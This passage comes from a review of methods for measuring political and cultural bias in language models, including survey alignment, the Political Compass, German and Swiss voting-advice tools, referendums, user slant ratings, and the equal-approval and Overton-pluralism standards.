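| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

The two studies collected answers differently, which may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues showed the models five examples and had them write out a percentage for each option. Wedgwood and colleagues had the models pick one option. A single choice can't match the spread of answers in a divided population, however accurately the model could estimate it. In the immigration example, the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.23. GPT-5.4's average gap when predicting was 0.27, so its predictions may have been closer to the best possible result than they look.

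Building a model locally doesn't guarantee that its answers will match local opinion. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models developed for Indian users and five global ones on 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. All the global models and three of the Indian ones were closer to American opinion. The other three Indian models were about equally close to both. For example, 53% of Indian respondents called military rule a good way to govern and 17% called it very bad. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, assigned 98% probability to "very bad", the answer that 63% of Americans gave.

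### Evenly split groups look better represented

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that scores like these may describe the population more than the model. Their argument depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. For a question with $k$ options and shares $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, the normalised entropy is

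$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 1 when the options are equally popular and 0 when everyone agrees. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health insurance. All the models favoured or avoided particular option letters, especially "A". The researchers removed this effect by averaging each model's answers over different orders of the options. Models trained only on text then split their answers nearly evenly among the options on every question, even when asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The answers of models with further training varied more, but they were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the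 census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, its OpinionQA score is 0.95 for a group that splits 55–45 and 0.60 for a group that splits 90–10. The model seems to represent the first group much better, though its answers use no information about either. The scores would be the same if each group's majority gave the opposite answer.

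Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that text-only models resembled moderates and poorer people because of who writes on the internet, and that models represented older people badly partly because few of them had worked as raters. But in these polls, people on low incomes and moderates spread their answers across the options more evenly than any other income or political group, and people over 65 did so less evenly than any other age group. A model that answered at random would produce the same ranking, so the scores alone can't support either explanation.

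The critique is strongest for models that give balanced answers, and many later models don't. If a model always picks one side of a yes-or-no question, its score for a group is the share of the group on that side. Over many questions, if it sides with the majority half the time, it averages 0.5 both for groups that split 55–45 and for groups that split 90–10, so evenly split groups lose their advantage. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found answers of this kind, which were strongly biased and varied little on each topic, with the bias changing at random between topics. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted to answer as members of particular groups, failed more often on the questions that divided people most, where a model that gave balanced answers should have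 done better.

The Indian example also counts against the critique. Indian respondents were more evenly split on military rule than Americans were, so random answers would have put Sarvam-M closer to Indians. Its answers on that question were closer to Americans', which must have another cause. However, near-random answers could explain why the three Indian models were about equally close to both countries.

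Models can also look well aligned with a country just because the country is typical. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models to answer a values questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers for different countries were similar and close to the middle of the scale. By simple distance, India was the best match, because Indian answers are close to the global average. The researchers therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from the country. On this corrected measure, the models still matched the United States well, giving it the highest score, 1.99, while India scored 1.02. A model that gave the global average for every country would score about 1, and 15 of the 20 countries scored less than that, so for most countries this constant answer would have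 been at least as good.

Individual models' positions are also unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved models by more than the typical difference between countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed ten models on a map of national values. All ten landed in the half that emphasises self-expression, as earlier work had found for Western-leaning models. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries. In 42% of the cases that could be checked, the noise in a model's answers to a question was larger than the differences between models.

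Together, these studies reasonably support the claim that many models lean towards Western opinion. They give much less support for ranking models, or for claiming that a model represents widows worse than married people. A researcher who reports such a score should at least report what a random model and a model that always gives the average would have scored.

### The most common answer, the average or the whole distribution

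Even an accurate survey doesn't determine how a model should respond to one person's question. It supports three different alignment targets, which we can compare using the immigration poll.

If the target is the most common answer, every user hears that the government should restrict immigration "a fair amount", although 60% of the public disagree. When there are only two options, the most common answer is also the majority's, but if support for a policy slips from 51% to 49%, the model reverses its answer for everyone. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), which uses each group's most common answer as its label, checks for this by measuring the margin between the two most common answers. When the margin is small, a few more respondents could change the label.

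To use the average, a researcher has to number the options. If they are numbered 1 to 4, the average answer is 2.3, so the model should recommend slightly less than "a fair amount". The average changes gradually as opinion changes, but it can be a position that nobody holds. If half the public answered "a great deal" and half "not at all", the average would be halfway between "a fair amount" and "not much", and the model would give everyone a moderate answer.

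A model that reproduces the whole distribution gets a perfect OpinionQA score, but it also tells one user in five, at random, that the government should restrict immigration a great deal, and one in ten that it shouldn't restrict it at all. This is as inconsistent as the random answers about GM food. Copying the distribution makes more sense when the model stands in for a population, for example to try out a questionnaire before a real survey. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off, on World Values Survey questions, between matching a country and keeping answers varied.

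A developer could instead train the model to describe the distribution, saying that 60% of people want at least a fair amount of restriction and 40% want less. Every user then gets the same answer, and anyone can check it against the survey. Results from Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models are better at predicting people's opinions than at adopting them. But a user who asked what the government should do may want arguments rather than a description of what the public thinks.

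### Whose world opinion?

"The global population" isn't a single reference point. Imagine a world with one country of 900 million people, where 30% support a policy, and nine countries of 10 million, where 80% do. If each country counts equally, average support is

$$\frac{30 + 9 \times 80}{10} = 75\%$$

If each person counts equally, it is

$$\frac{900 \times 30 + 90 \times 80}{990} \approx 35\%$$

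A model that supports the policy 55% of the time is about 20 points too low by the first measure and about 20 points too high by the second. The majority also switches from supporting the policy to opposing it.

Counting people equally gives no one extra weight because of where they live, but it lets a few very large countries outweigh the rest. Counting countries equally keeps the views of small countries from being lost, but each person in the large country above has only a ninetieth of the weight of a person in a small one. Pooling the raw responses to an international survey gives countries roughly equal weight if the national samples are of similar size, even if nobody chose that weighting. A company might prefer to weight people by how much they use its model, which would favour places with good internet access.

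Durmus and colleagues compare the model with each country separately, so they don't have to combine the countries. That is enough for measuring, but a developer who wants one model for everyone does have to combine them. Liu and colleagues suggest the average human distribution as the ideal, since no model can match every country at once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was further from most countries' opinions than that average was, especially from those of developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

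The other option is to match each user's own country. A user in Cairo would then get answers close to Egyptian opinion, even if that user disagreed with most Egyptians. The model also has to guess where the user belongs. Someone writing in Arabic could be from Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, and Wedgwood and colleagues ask whether speaking a language should imply anything about a person's values.

### People surveys miss, and opinions that change

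Pollsters correct their samples by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups. This works only for traits the pollster knows about. If people who distrust institutions are less likely to take part, weighting by age and income won't fully correct for their under-representation. Respondents may also give the answer they think is acceptable, a problem Santurkar and colleagues note in the polls they used.

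Language can exclude people as well. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, so speakers of smaller languages have to answer in another language or not at all. Some people who take part don't answer every question. In the figures on military rule, 19% of the Indian responses were refusals. Leaving them out, as many comparisons do, raises the share who approve from 53% to 65%.

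Opinions also change after a survey ends. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022, so a test in late 2026 compares a model with answers that are at least four years old. If public opinion has changed since then and the model's answers have changed with it, the test will count this as bias. Some questions become outdated, such as whether people approve of Joe Biden's performance as president.

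Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the survey, using 75 questions common to all three waves, and found that both models were closest to the latest one. They assume this is desirable, which it probably is for a model that should reflect the public. But the alignment target then changes whenever public opinion does, even on questions where a developer might expect the right answer to stay the same.

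### When most people may be wrong

The strongest reason not to train a model towards public opinion is that the public can be mistaken or unjust, and a model that matched it exactly would reproduce its prejudices along with its values. For example, the World Values Survey includes a question about whether men make better business executives than women. If most people in some country agreed that they do, a model that matched them would tell a woman there that men are generally better at senior jobs when she asked whether to apply for one.

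The researchers who built these tests mostly accept this. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar says that OpinionQA "is not a benchmark that should be optimized". Wedgwood and colleagues say that matching the survey doesn't make a model morally or politically correct.

A supporter of democratic choice can reply that someone has to choose the model's values. If a developer decides that the 53% of Indian respondents who approve of military rule are wrong, a company that Indian citizens can't vote out has overruled them. Past elites, like past majorities, have been wrong about many things, and the developer's staff have prejudices too. They are also far fewer and less varied than the people in a national survey.

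This reply has some force on questions of value, but much less on questions of fact, such as whether a food is safe. Democracies also protect some rights from majority vote. A developer could similarly use surveys only within limits, such as equal treatment of men and women, but someone would then have to choose the limits.

The democratic argument also doesn't show that a model should repeat the majority's opinion. Democracies let the majority decide on laws but let the minority keep arguing, which is how a majority can discover that it was wrong. A widely used model that gave everyone the prevailing view would make that discovery harder. People who answer a poll also aren't making a decision. They may have thought about the question for only a few seconds, without hearing the arguments on either side, and nobody told them that their answers might determine what a chatbot tells other people.

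## Elections, parties and referendums as the reference point

Voters know they are making a decision, unlike people who answer a poll. Before a referendum, voters usually have weeks to hear both sides, and the result applies to everyone. Parties publish their positions before an election, and voters can punish them afterwards. These are good reasons to compare language models with parties, parliaments or referendum results. But one of the most popular political tests for models, the Political Compass, has no connection to any electorate.

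### Who sets the zero of the Political Compass

The Political Compass consists of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but can't choose a neutral answer. The website uses a secret formula to turn their answers into scores from −10 to +10 on an economic axis and a social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers and recording the scores. It found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither.

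On both axes, zero is the average score someone would get by answering at random. What counts as zero therefore depends on which statements the makers chose and how they weighted them, not on what any group of people thinks. If they replaced a statement that only committed socialists accept with one that most people accept, many people's scores would move left even though their views had not changed.

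The Political Compass describes its test as "applicable to all democracies". It rejects calls to "blow with prevailing political winds" and narrow the scale. A fixed zero makes results from different years easier to compare, but we have no reason to think that the average voter in any particular country stands at zero, and the test's statements have hardly changed since 2001.

### When a test rules out balanced answers

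In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models this test. In 10 of them, the prompts pushed the models to pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested gave no usable answer to any statement. In a sample of 100 unusable answers from ten models, 63% argued both sides. More insistent instructions, including a warning that the user would lose their job, got some models to pick an option but hardly ever worked on GPT-4. These results fit the suggestion in *The Neutral Mask* that the reported lean may come from the format.

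Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. The model was in the libertarian-left quadrant both times, so the direction of its measured bias stayed the same, but the size more than doubled. When the researchers asked for a blog post or a speech instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements.

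Those models are now obsolete. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, tests eight newer open models and averages each one's scores over 300 combinations of language, wording, answer order and other details. The larger models still lean libertarian-left after this averaging, which is better evidence of a real tendency than a single run. But changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the order of the options can matter even more. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of the social axis, unless the tester also reversed the order.

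The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero on both axes because its answers cancelled out, not because they were moderate. Half pointed left and half right, as random answers would, and it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly 80% of the statements. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction. Telling that model to answer as a centrist mostly made its answers milder. It chose the "strongly" options much less often, but 64% of its economic answers still pointed left.

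### Germany's party questionnaire

Voting-advice questionnaires use parties as the reference point. Before a major election, parties give their positions on a list of statements, and voters answer the same list to see which party agrees with them most. Some also place the parties on a map. *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014) describes one from the 2009 European elections, whose designers assigned each of 30 statements to a dimension and placed each party at the average of its answers.

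Germany's version, the Wahl-O-Mat, comes from the government's agency for civic education and had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Each statement scores 1 if the user and the party give the same answer, 0.5 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if they disagree. A model that answered "neutral" every time would score 50% agreement with every party that always took a side.

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put these statements to several open models. To get a single left-right score, they turned each model's agreement with the five main parties in parliament into an imaginary share of seats. They then spaced the parties evenly in seating order: Die Linke at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. On average, the models scored about 0.14 to the left of zero.

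This zero is the position of the Greens, whom Exler and colleagues describe as centre-left. A model also scores zero if it agrees equally with all five parties, however many people voted for each. Exler and colleagues put the parliament that Germans elected at 0.37 to the right of zero, but their formula gives about 0.21 with the seats that the parties won. Measuring from the elected parliament instead of the seating plan raises the models' leftward bias from about 0.14 to about 0.35.

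The zero also moves when parties enter or leave parliament. After the 2021 election, the liberal FDP sat between the Greens and the CDU/CSU, so the same method would have put zero between the Greens and the FDP. The FDP lost all its seats in 2025, which left the Greens in the middle position, so a model could get a different score even if its answers hadn't changed.

The paper's title refers to its finding that larger models were further left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 0.09, and the largest averaged 0.22. However, random answers agree about equally with all the parties, so they score near zero here too. The small models may be more centrist, or they may answer less consistently, like the smallest Gemma.

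### One Swiss study with three reference points

Barmettler compared language models with Switzerland's politicians, parties and electorate. The politicians were 184 members of the National Council who had answered Smartvote, a voting-advice questionnaire, before the 2023 election. Smartvote asks about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and offers four answers ranging from yes to no. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 questions to map the members' opinions, then placed 66 language models on the map.

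All the models clustered in a small area to the left of the members' average position. Chinese and Western models didn't differ significantly. The members' average counts each member once, so the right-wing SVP, with 58 of the 184 members, pulls it to the right. If each of the six parties counted equally, the average would move left and the models would look less biased.

The eight models that also completed the second half of the study showed a similar lean, generally agreeing less with parties further to the right. The average rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell at every step.

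The second half used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summary of each proposal and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused almost every time, so the main results cover the other eight. The reference point was now each party's official voting recommendation. The average correlation changed to +0.34, and all eight models moved in the same direction. Agreement was highest in the middle, with five of the eight agreeing most with Die Mitte, a centre party, so the change doesn't mean that the models had become right-wing. If the six parties' 184 members line up from left to right with no overlap between parties, the middle member also belongs to Die Mitte.

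Some of the change comes from the answer scales. On Smartvote, a model that answers "rather yes" when a party answers "rather no" still gets an agreement score of 75%, because the score depends on the squared distance between the answers. In a referendum, a yes and a no count as zero agreement. This difference in scoring makes the 37-point fall in agreement with the left-wing SP hard to interpret. The shift towards the centre is more reliable, but the questions and the reference point changed along with the scale, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

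Testing models on concrete proposals doesn't always remove their leftward lean. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and they still came out left-leaning or centrist.

The third reference point in the Swiss study was the voters' decision. The table shows how each model voted when given the German summaries, and how often it gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

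| Model | Voted yes | Matched the voters | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Command A | 50% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 72.9% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 70.8% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 69.6% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 60.4% | 83.3% |

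How often a model agrees with voters doesn't show whether it leans left or right, since it can differ from them in either direction. The agreement rate also needs a baseline for comparison. Judging from the figures, voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals, so a program that always voted no would have matched them 54% of the time. Grok, which voted yes on only three proposals, matched them on just three more than that program would have.

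Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Llama answered yes to 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral's share of yes answers rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, although it answered only about 28 of the Romansh questions. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons vote differently on some issues, but the models' German and French answers didn't differ in the same way.

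### Why the models moved to the centre

Barmettler's preferred explanation is aversion to change. A no vote keeps the law as it is, and Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties. A model that rejects proposals of every kind will therefore agree less with the left, even if it has no preference for right-wing policies. Grok's votes fit this explanation well. It voted no on 91% of proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% where yes was the conservative one. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. By Sunstein's argument, this is a bias towards the status quo, which a left-right scale can't detect.

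But the other six models voted yes about half the time or more, so a general tendency to vote no can't explain their shift. They may have memorized the results, since news reports about most of these referendums were probably in their training data. GPT-5.4 got 47 of the 48 right. Barmettler found that models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, but Command A and Llama each had only eight such votes. Llama's rate fell from 75% to 62.5%, and with so few votes the test could easily miss a real effect.

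Barmettler also argues that memory couldn't explain the move to the centre, because remembering a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. This seems wrong, because a model that always gives the winning answer will agree most with the party that wins most often, and that is likely to be a centre party if neither the left nor the right can win without its voters. Memory doesn't explain every model's agreement with the centre, though. DeepSeek matched the voters less than 70% of the time but agreed with Die Mitte on 88% of votes and with the government's recommendation on 89%.

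### Writing about Swedish politics

People ask chatbots to write things more often than they ask them to vote. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested such writing requests in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 political proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a social media post, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. They sent 148,302 requests in total to six models. Another language model then rated each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The researchers had not yet finished checking those ratings against human ones.

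For 97 of the proposals, the researchers could compare the models' responses to the neutral requests with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, at average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarised the results by placing every model except Grok in the middle of Swedish politics.

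The distances are weak evidence about the middle. The parties' positions are +2, +1, −1 or −2, never 0. A model that wrote balanced text about everything would score 0 each time, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, between 1 and 2. It would seem closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party believed. GPT comes close to this case, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were balanced.

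The other models may have been going along with the request. No model wrote mainly against any of the proposals when the wording was neutral, although some proposals were left-wing and others right-wing. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). The wording may have encouraged this, because the researchers' example of a neutral request is for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

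Grok was more consistent on these issues. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), strongly supported repeal (+1.92), and was more favourable than the others to deporting dual citizens. An earlier version had voted no on nearly everything in Switzerland, yet Grok wrote one-sidedly in favour of more proposals than any other model. Its tendency to reject change seems not to carry over from ballots to writing tasks.

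### The median voter as an alignment target

A referendum is the best source for a developer who wants a model to follow the median voter. On a single yes-or-no question, the median voter is on the winning side, but a median across several issues exists only under stricter conditions. Voters' views are harder to infer from a general election, because a vote for a party covers dozens of issues. Election results also leave out people who didn't vote or weren't allowed to, though a chatbot may serve them too.

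The political centre differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier American study that used a similar method and found that all the models it tested were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the difference is partly due to Swedish politics being further left in general. If so, the same answers could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Views also differ within a country, so a position held by the national majority can be a minority view in one region, as sometimes happens in French-speaking Switzerland.

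A reference point based on votes can also change overnight. In the Swiss referendums, the winning side's share ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%, and eight votes had a margin of under three points. A model trained to give the winning answer would be just as firm after the closest vote as after the most decisive one. When the vote is close, a small change in opinion could reverse the target, as it could with a poll's most common answer.

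Undecided people are most likely to ask for help before the vote, when the model has no result to match and can only guess who will win. A model can predict referendums correctly without being centrist, so GPT-5.4's 97.9% may show knowledge of Swiss voters rather than agreement with them. Researchers could test this by asking a model, before a referendum, how it would vote and which side it expects to win. The most informative cases would be those where it votes against the side it expects to win. If it never did so over many referendums, its votes would probably be predictions.

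A widely used model could also influence the result that testers later compare it with. Barmettler cites a survey in which 67% of Smartvote users said it had influenced their vote. If a chatbot recommends the side it predicts will win, and some undecided voters follow its advice, that side becomes more likely to win. The chatbot's measured bias then falls because voters have moved towards its position.

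## User ratings and the standard of equal approval

A tester can compare a model with a position taken from polls or elections, or can show people the model's responses and ask whether they seem slanted. In the second method, the reference point is each reader's own idea of neutral, which nobody has to write down and which can differ between readers.

### Asking readers which way a response leans

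In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared anonymous responses head to head, making 180,126 evaluations. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they judged whether one response was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and the direction of any bias.

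In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Harrison (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. The perceived lean varied a lot between models. On a scale where negative scores mean a lean towards the Democrats, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17 and was seen as leaning left on 27 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and was seen as having no lean on 21.

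The Democrats' ratings are the most informative. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes the "hostile media effect", a well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even careful, balanced news stories as biased against their side. If the models were neutral and this effect explained the ratings, Democrats should have seen a lean to the right. They mostly saw a lean to the left, so Republican suspicion can't be the whole explanation, though it may still explain why Republicans thought the lean was larger.

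The average rating has a weakness, because the two parties put zero in different places. Suppose Republicans score a response at −0.25 and Democrats score it at −0.05. Both parties would see a rewrite that raises both scores by 0.05 as an improvement, but they would disagree about any further increase. If the sample has equal numbers of each, the average reaches zero when Republicans are at −0.10 and Democrats at +0.10, so each side thinks the response favours the other. With twice as many Democrats as Republicans, it reaches zero at about −0.13 and +0.07. The sample's make-up therefore affects which response counts as unslanted.

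In a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of ratings of the major models released by late summer 2025. Readers saw a noticeable left lean in every model except Gemini. The lean they saw was strongest in Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, has promised to make it politically neutral.

### The effect of asking for neutrality

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. By default, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that the death penalty should end because it gives people no second chance, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that American states remain divided. Readers saw less slant in the neutral versions and rated them better. Polarization Research Lab reports that the perceived left lean shrank particularly among Republicans.

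Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to responses that readers had scored as unslanted, even though partisans might have been expected to prefer responses that flatter them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a single model to serve both parties, although rating a response in a survey is different from choosing which chatbot to use every day.

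It's less clear what people were rewarding. Harrison notes that the neutral responses contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". The instruction changed both the tone and the coverage of the arguments, so some readers may have reacted to the cautious tone rather than to better coverage.

Hall also warns that readers can see accurate information as slanted and inaccurate information as neutral. He thinks even a plain "I'll just tell you facts" tone might come across as biased. The team doubts that this explains its own results, because the questions are mostly about values and people in both parties saw a slant. That's reasonable for the death penalty but less convincing for tariffs, where a good answer needs facts about prices and jobs. Hall also worries that neutral responses could reinforce the status quo, as Sunstein's argument would suggest.

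A slant rating also doesn't show whether a response is good or empty. A refusal could earn a perfect slant score while telling the user nothing, and so could "People disagree about the death penalty, and it is a complex issue", because neither favours anybody.

### Equal approval as a formula

Stray proposed equal approval, a standard that bland responses would fail. He based it on Wikipedia's policy that all the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. He suggested measuring approval by asking people on each side whether a response fairly includes their perspective.

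He first considered the simpler idea that a neutral model wouldn't change anyone's political opinions. Developers could train for this by penalising any shift in how users intend to vote. But good arguments sometimes ought to change people's minds, and this training would reward a model for hiding them, or even for lying.

Stray and colleagues later turned the proposal into a formula. For a user's prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' approval scores, from 0 to 1. A response is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$, if no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

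$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|$$

Restricting the choice to the frontier rules out bland responses. Suppose a one-line reply that "people disagree" scores 0.45 with both sides, while a response that argues both cases well scores 0.68 with one side and 0.69 with the other. The one-line reply is perfectly even, but both sides prefer the other response, so the one-line reply isn't on the frontier and is excluded before anyone compares imbalances.

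Along the frontier, raising one side's approval lowers the other's. If the frontier has no gaps and each side likes some responses more than the other side does, the two scores are equal at exactly one point. Stray and colleagues show that other measures of imbalance, such as the ratio of the scores, lead to the same point. Maximizing the lower of the two scores also leads to it.

Researchers can test only a few responses, and the neutral one is the best of those tested. If somebody later writes a better response, the earlier one will no longer meet the standard.

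### Twenty American issues

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 contested issues and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. For each issue, a survey question divided people into two sides. On abortion, for instance, one side wants it legal in all or most cases and the other wants it illegal in all or most cases. The team then collected ten questions per issue, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts.

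Each question got eight responses, 1,600 in total. Five were the default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one response for each side and a balanced one, which condensed the two one-sided responses into paragraphs of equal length, with a short opening and closing. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one response on each. The table shows each type of response's average approval, the share of issues on which it was on the frontier, and the share on which it was best by the equal-approval standard.

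| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Liberals and conservatives rated Grok's default responses almost equally on average, but those responses were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, at least one other type of response did better with one side and no worse with the other. Grok's average ratings were close partly because gaps on different issues cancelled out. Liberals liked its responses more on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. GPT's default responses had the largest gap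 between the sides, but liberals liked them so much that other responses rarely beat them with both sides.

This seems to conflict with Hall's finding that Grok leaned furthest left. The studies differed in the version of Grok, the questions, and whether people rated slant or approval, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

Every issue had a type of response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The researchers describe this as a high rate of approval, which is generous, since 0.50 on their scale means "neither agree nor disagree" with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means "agree". Even the balanced response averaged only 0.68 and 0.69, below "agree". Participants were also rating responses to a stranger's question, which was sometimes hostile, and approval was lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged.

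The definition applies to a single prompt, but the team had only about 19 ratings per response, so it pooled the ten questions on each issue. Pooling gives about 186 ratings for each type of response on each issue, divided between two sides. Since a tiny difference in approval can take a response off the frontier, some of the percentages in the table could change if the study were repeated. The balanced response's lead over Grok, about 0.08 with each side, is less likely to be due to chance.

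### What people give up for balance

People gave their highest ratings to responses that argued for their own side, at 0.74 for conservatives and 0.75 for liberals. Each side rated the balanced response about 0.06 lower. The drop was much larger on some issues, with conservatives' approval falling by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on moving police funding to social services.

Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to people disapproving of any inclusion of the other side. Some comments support this. For example, one participant complained that there are "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers. But the balanced response also had to fit both cases into 150 words, so each side got a shorter version of its argument. Testing a longer balanced response would show how much of the loss comes from shortening the arguments.

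The team asked participants about fairness as well as approval. On average, agreement that a response was "fair" was at most 2% lower when it presented both sides than when it took the participant's side. The researchers see this as good news, because it suggests that a model can be balanced without seeming much less fair. It's also a little worrying, because it means people consider a one-sided argument for their own position about as fair as a balanced one. Individual fairness ratings are therefore a poor test of even-handedness, and the standard works only because it compares ratings from both sides.

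### Counting the viewpoints in a response

Two sides are often too few. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure how many of the viewpoints in a population a response represents. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that count as reasonable in public debate. If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, the coverage of model $M$'s response is

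$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{v \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{v \text{ is represented}\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a viewpoint that the response represents and 0 for one that it leaves out. The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

To find the viewpoints, the researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions and vote on one another's statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike. Everyone also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' responses represented their own perspective. A viewpoint counted as represented if its group's average rating was at least 4.

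On gun control, they found six viewpoints. A response that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six, for a score of 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and the same response would score about 0.66. Both versions use full coverage as the reference point, but omitting minority viewpoints lowers the score much less in the second.

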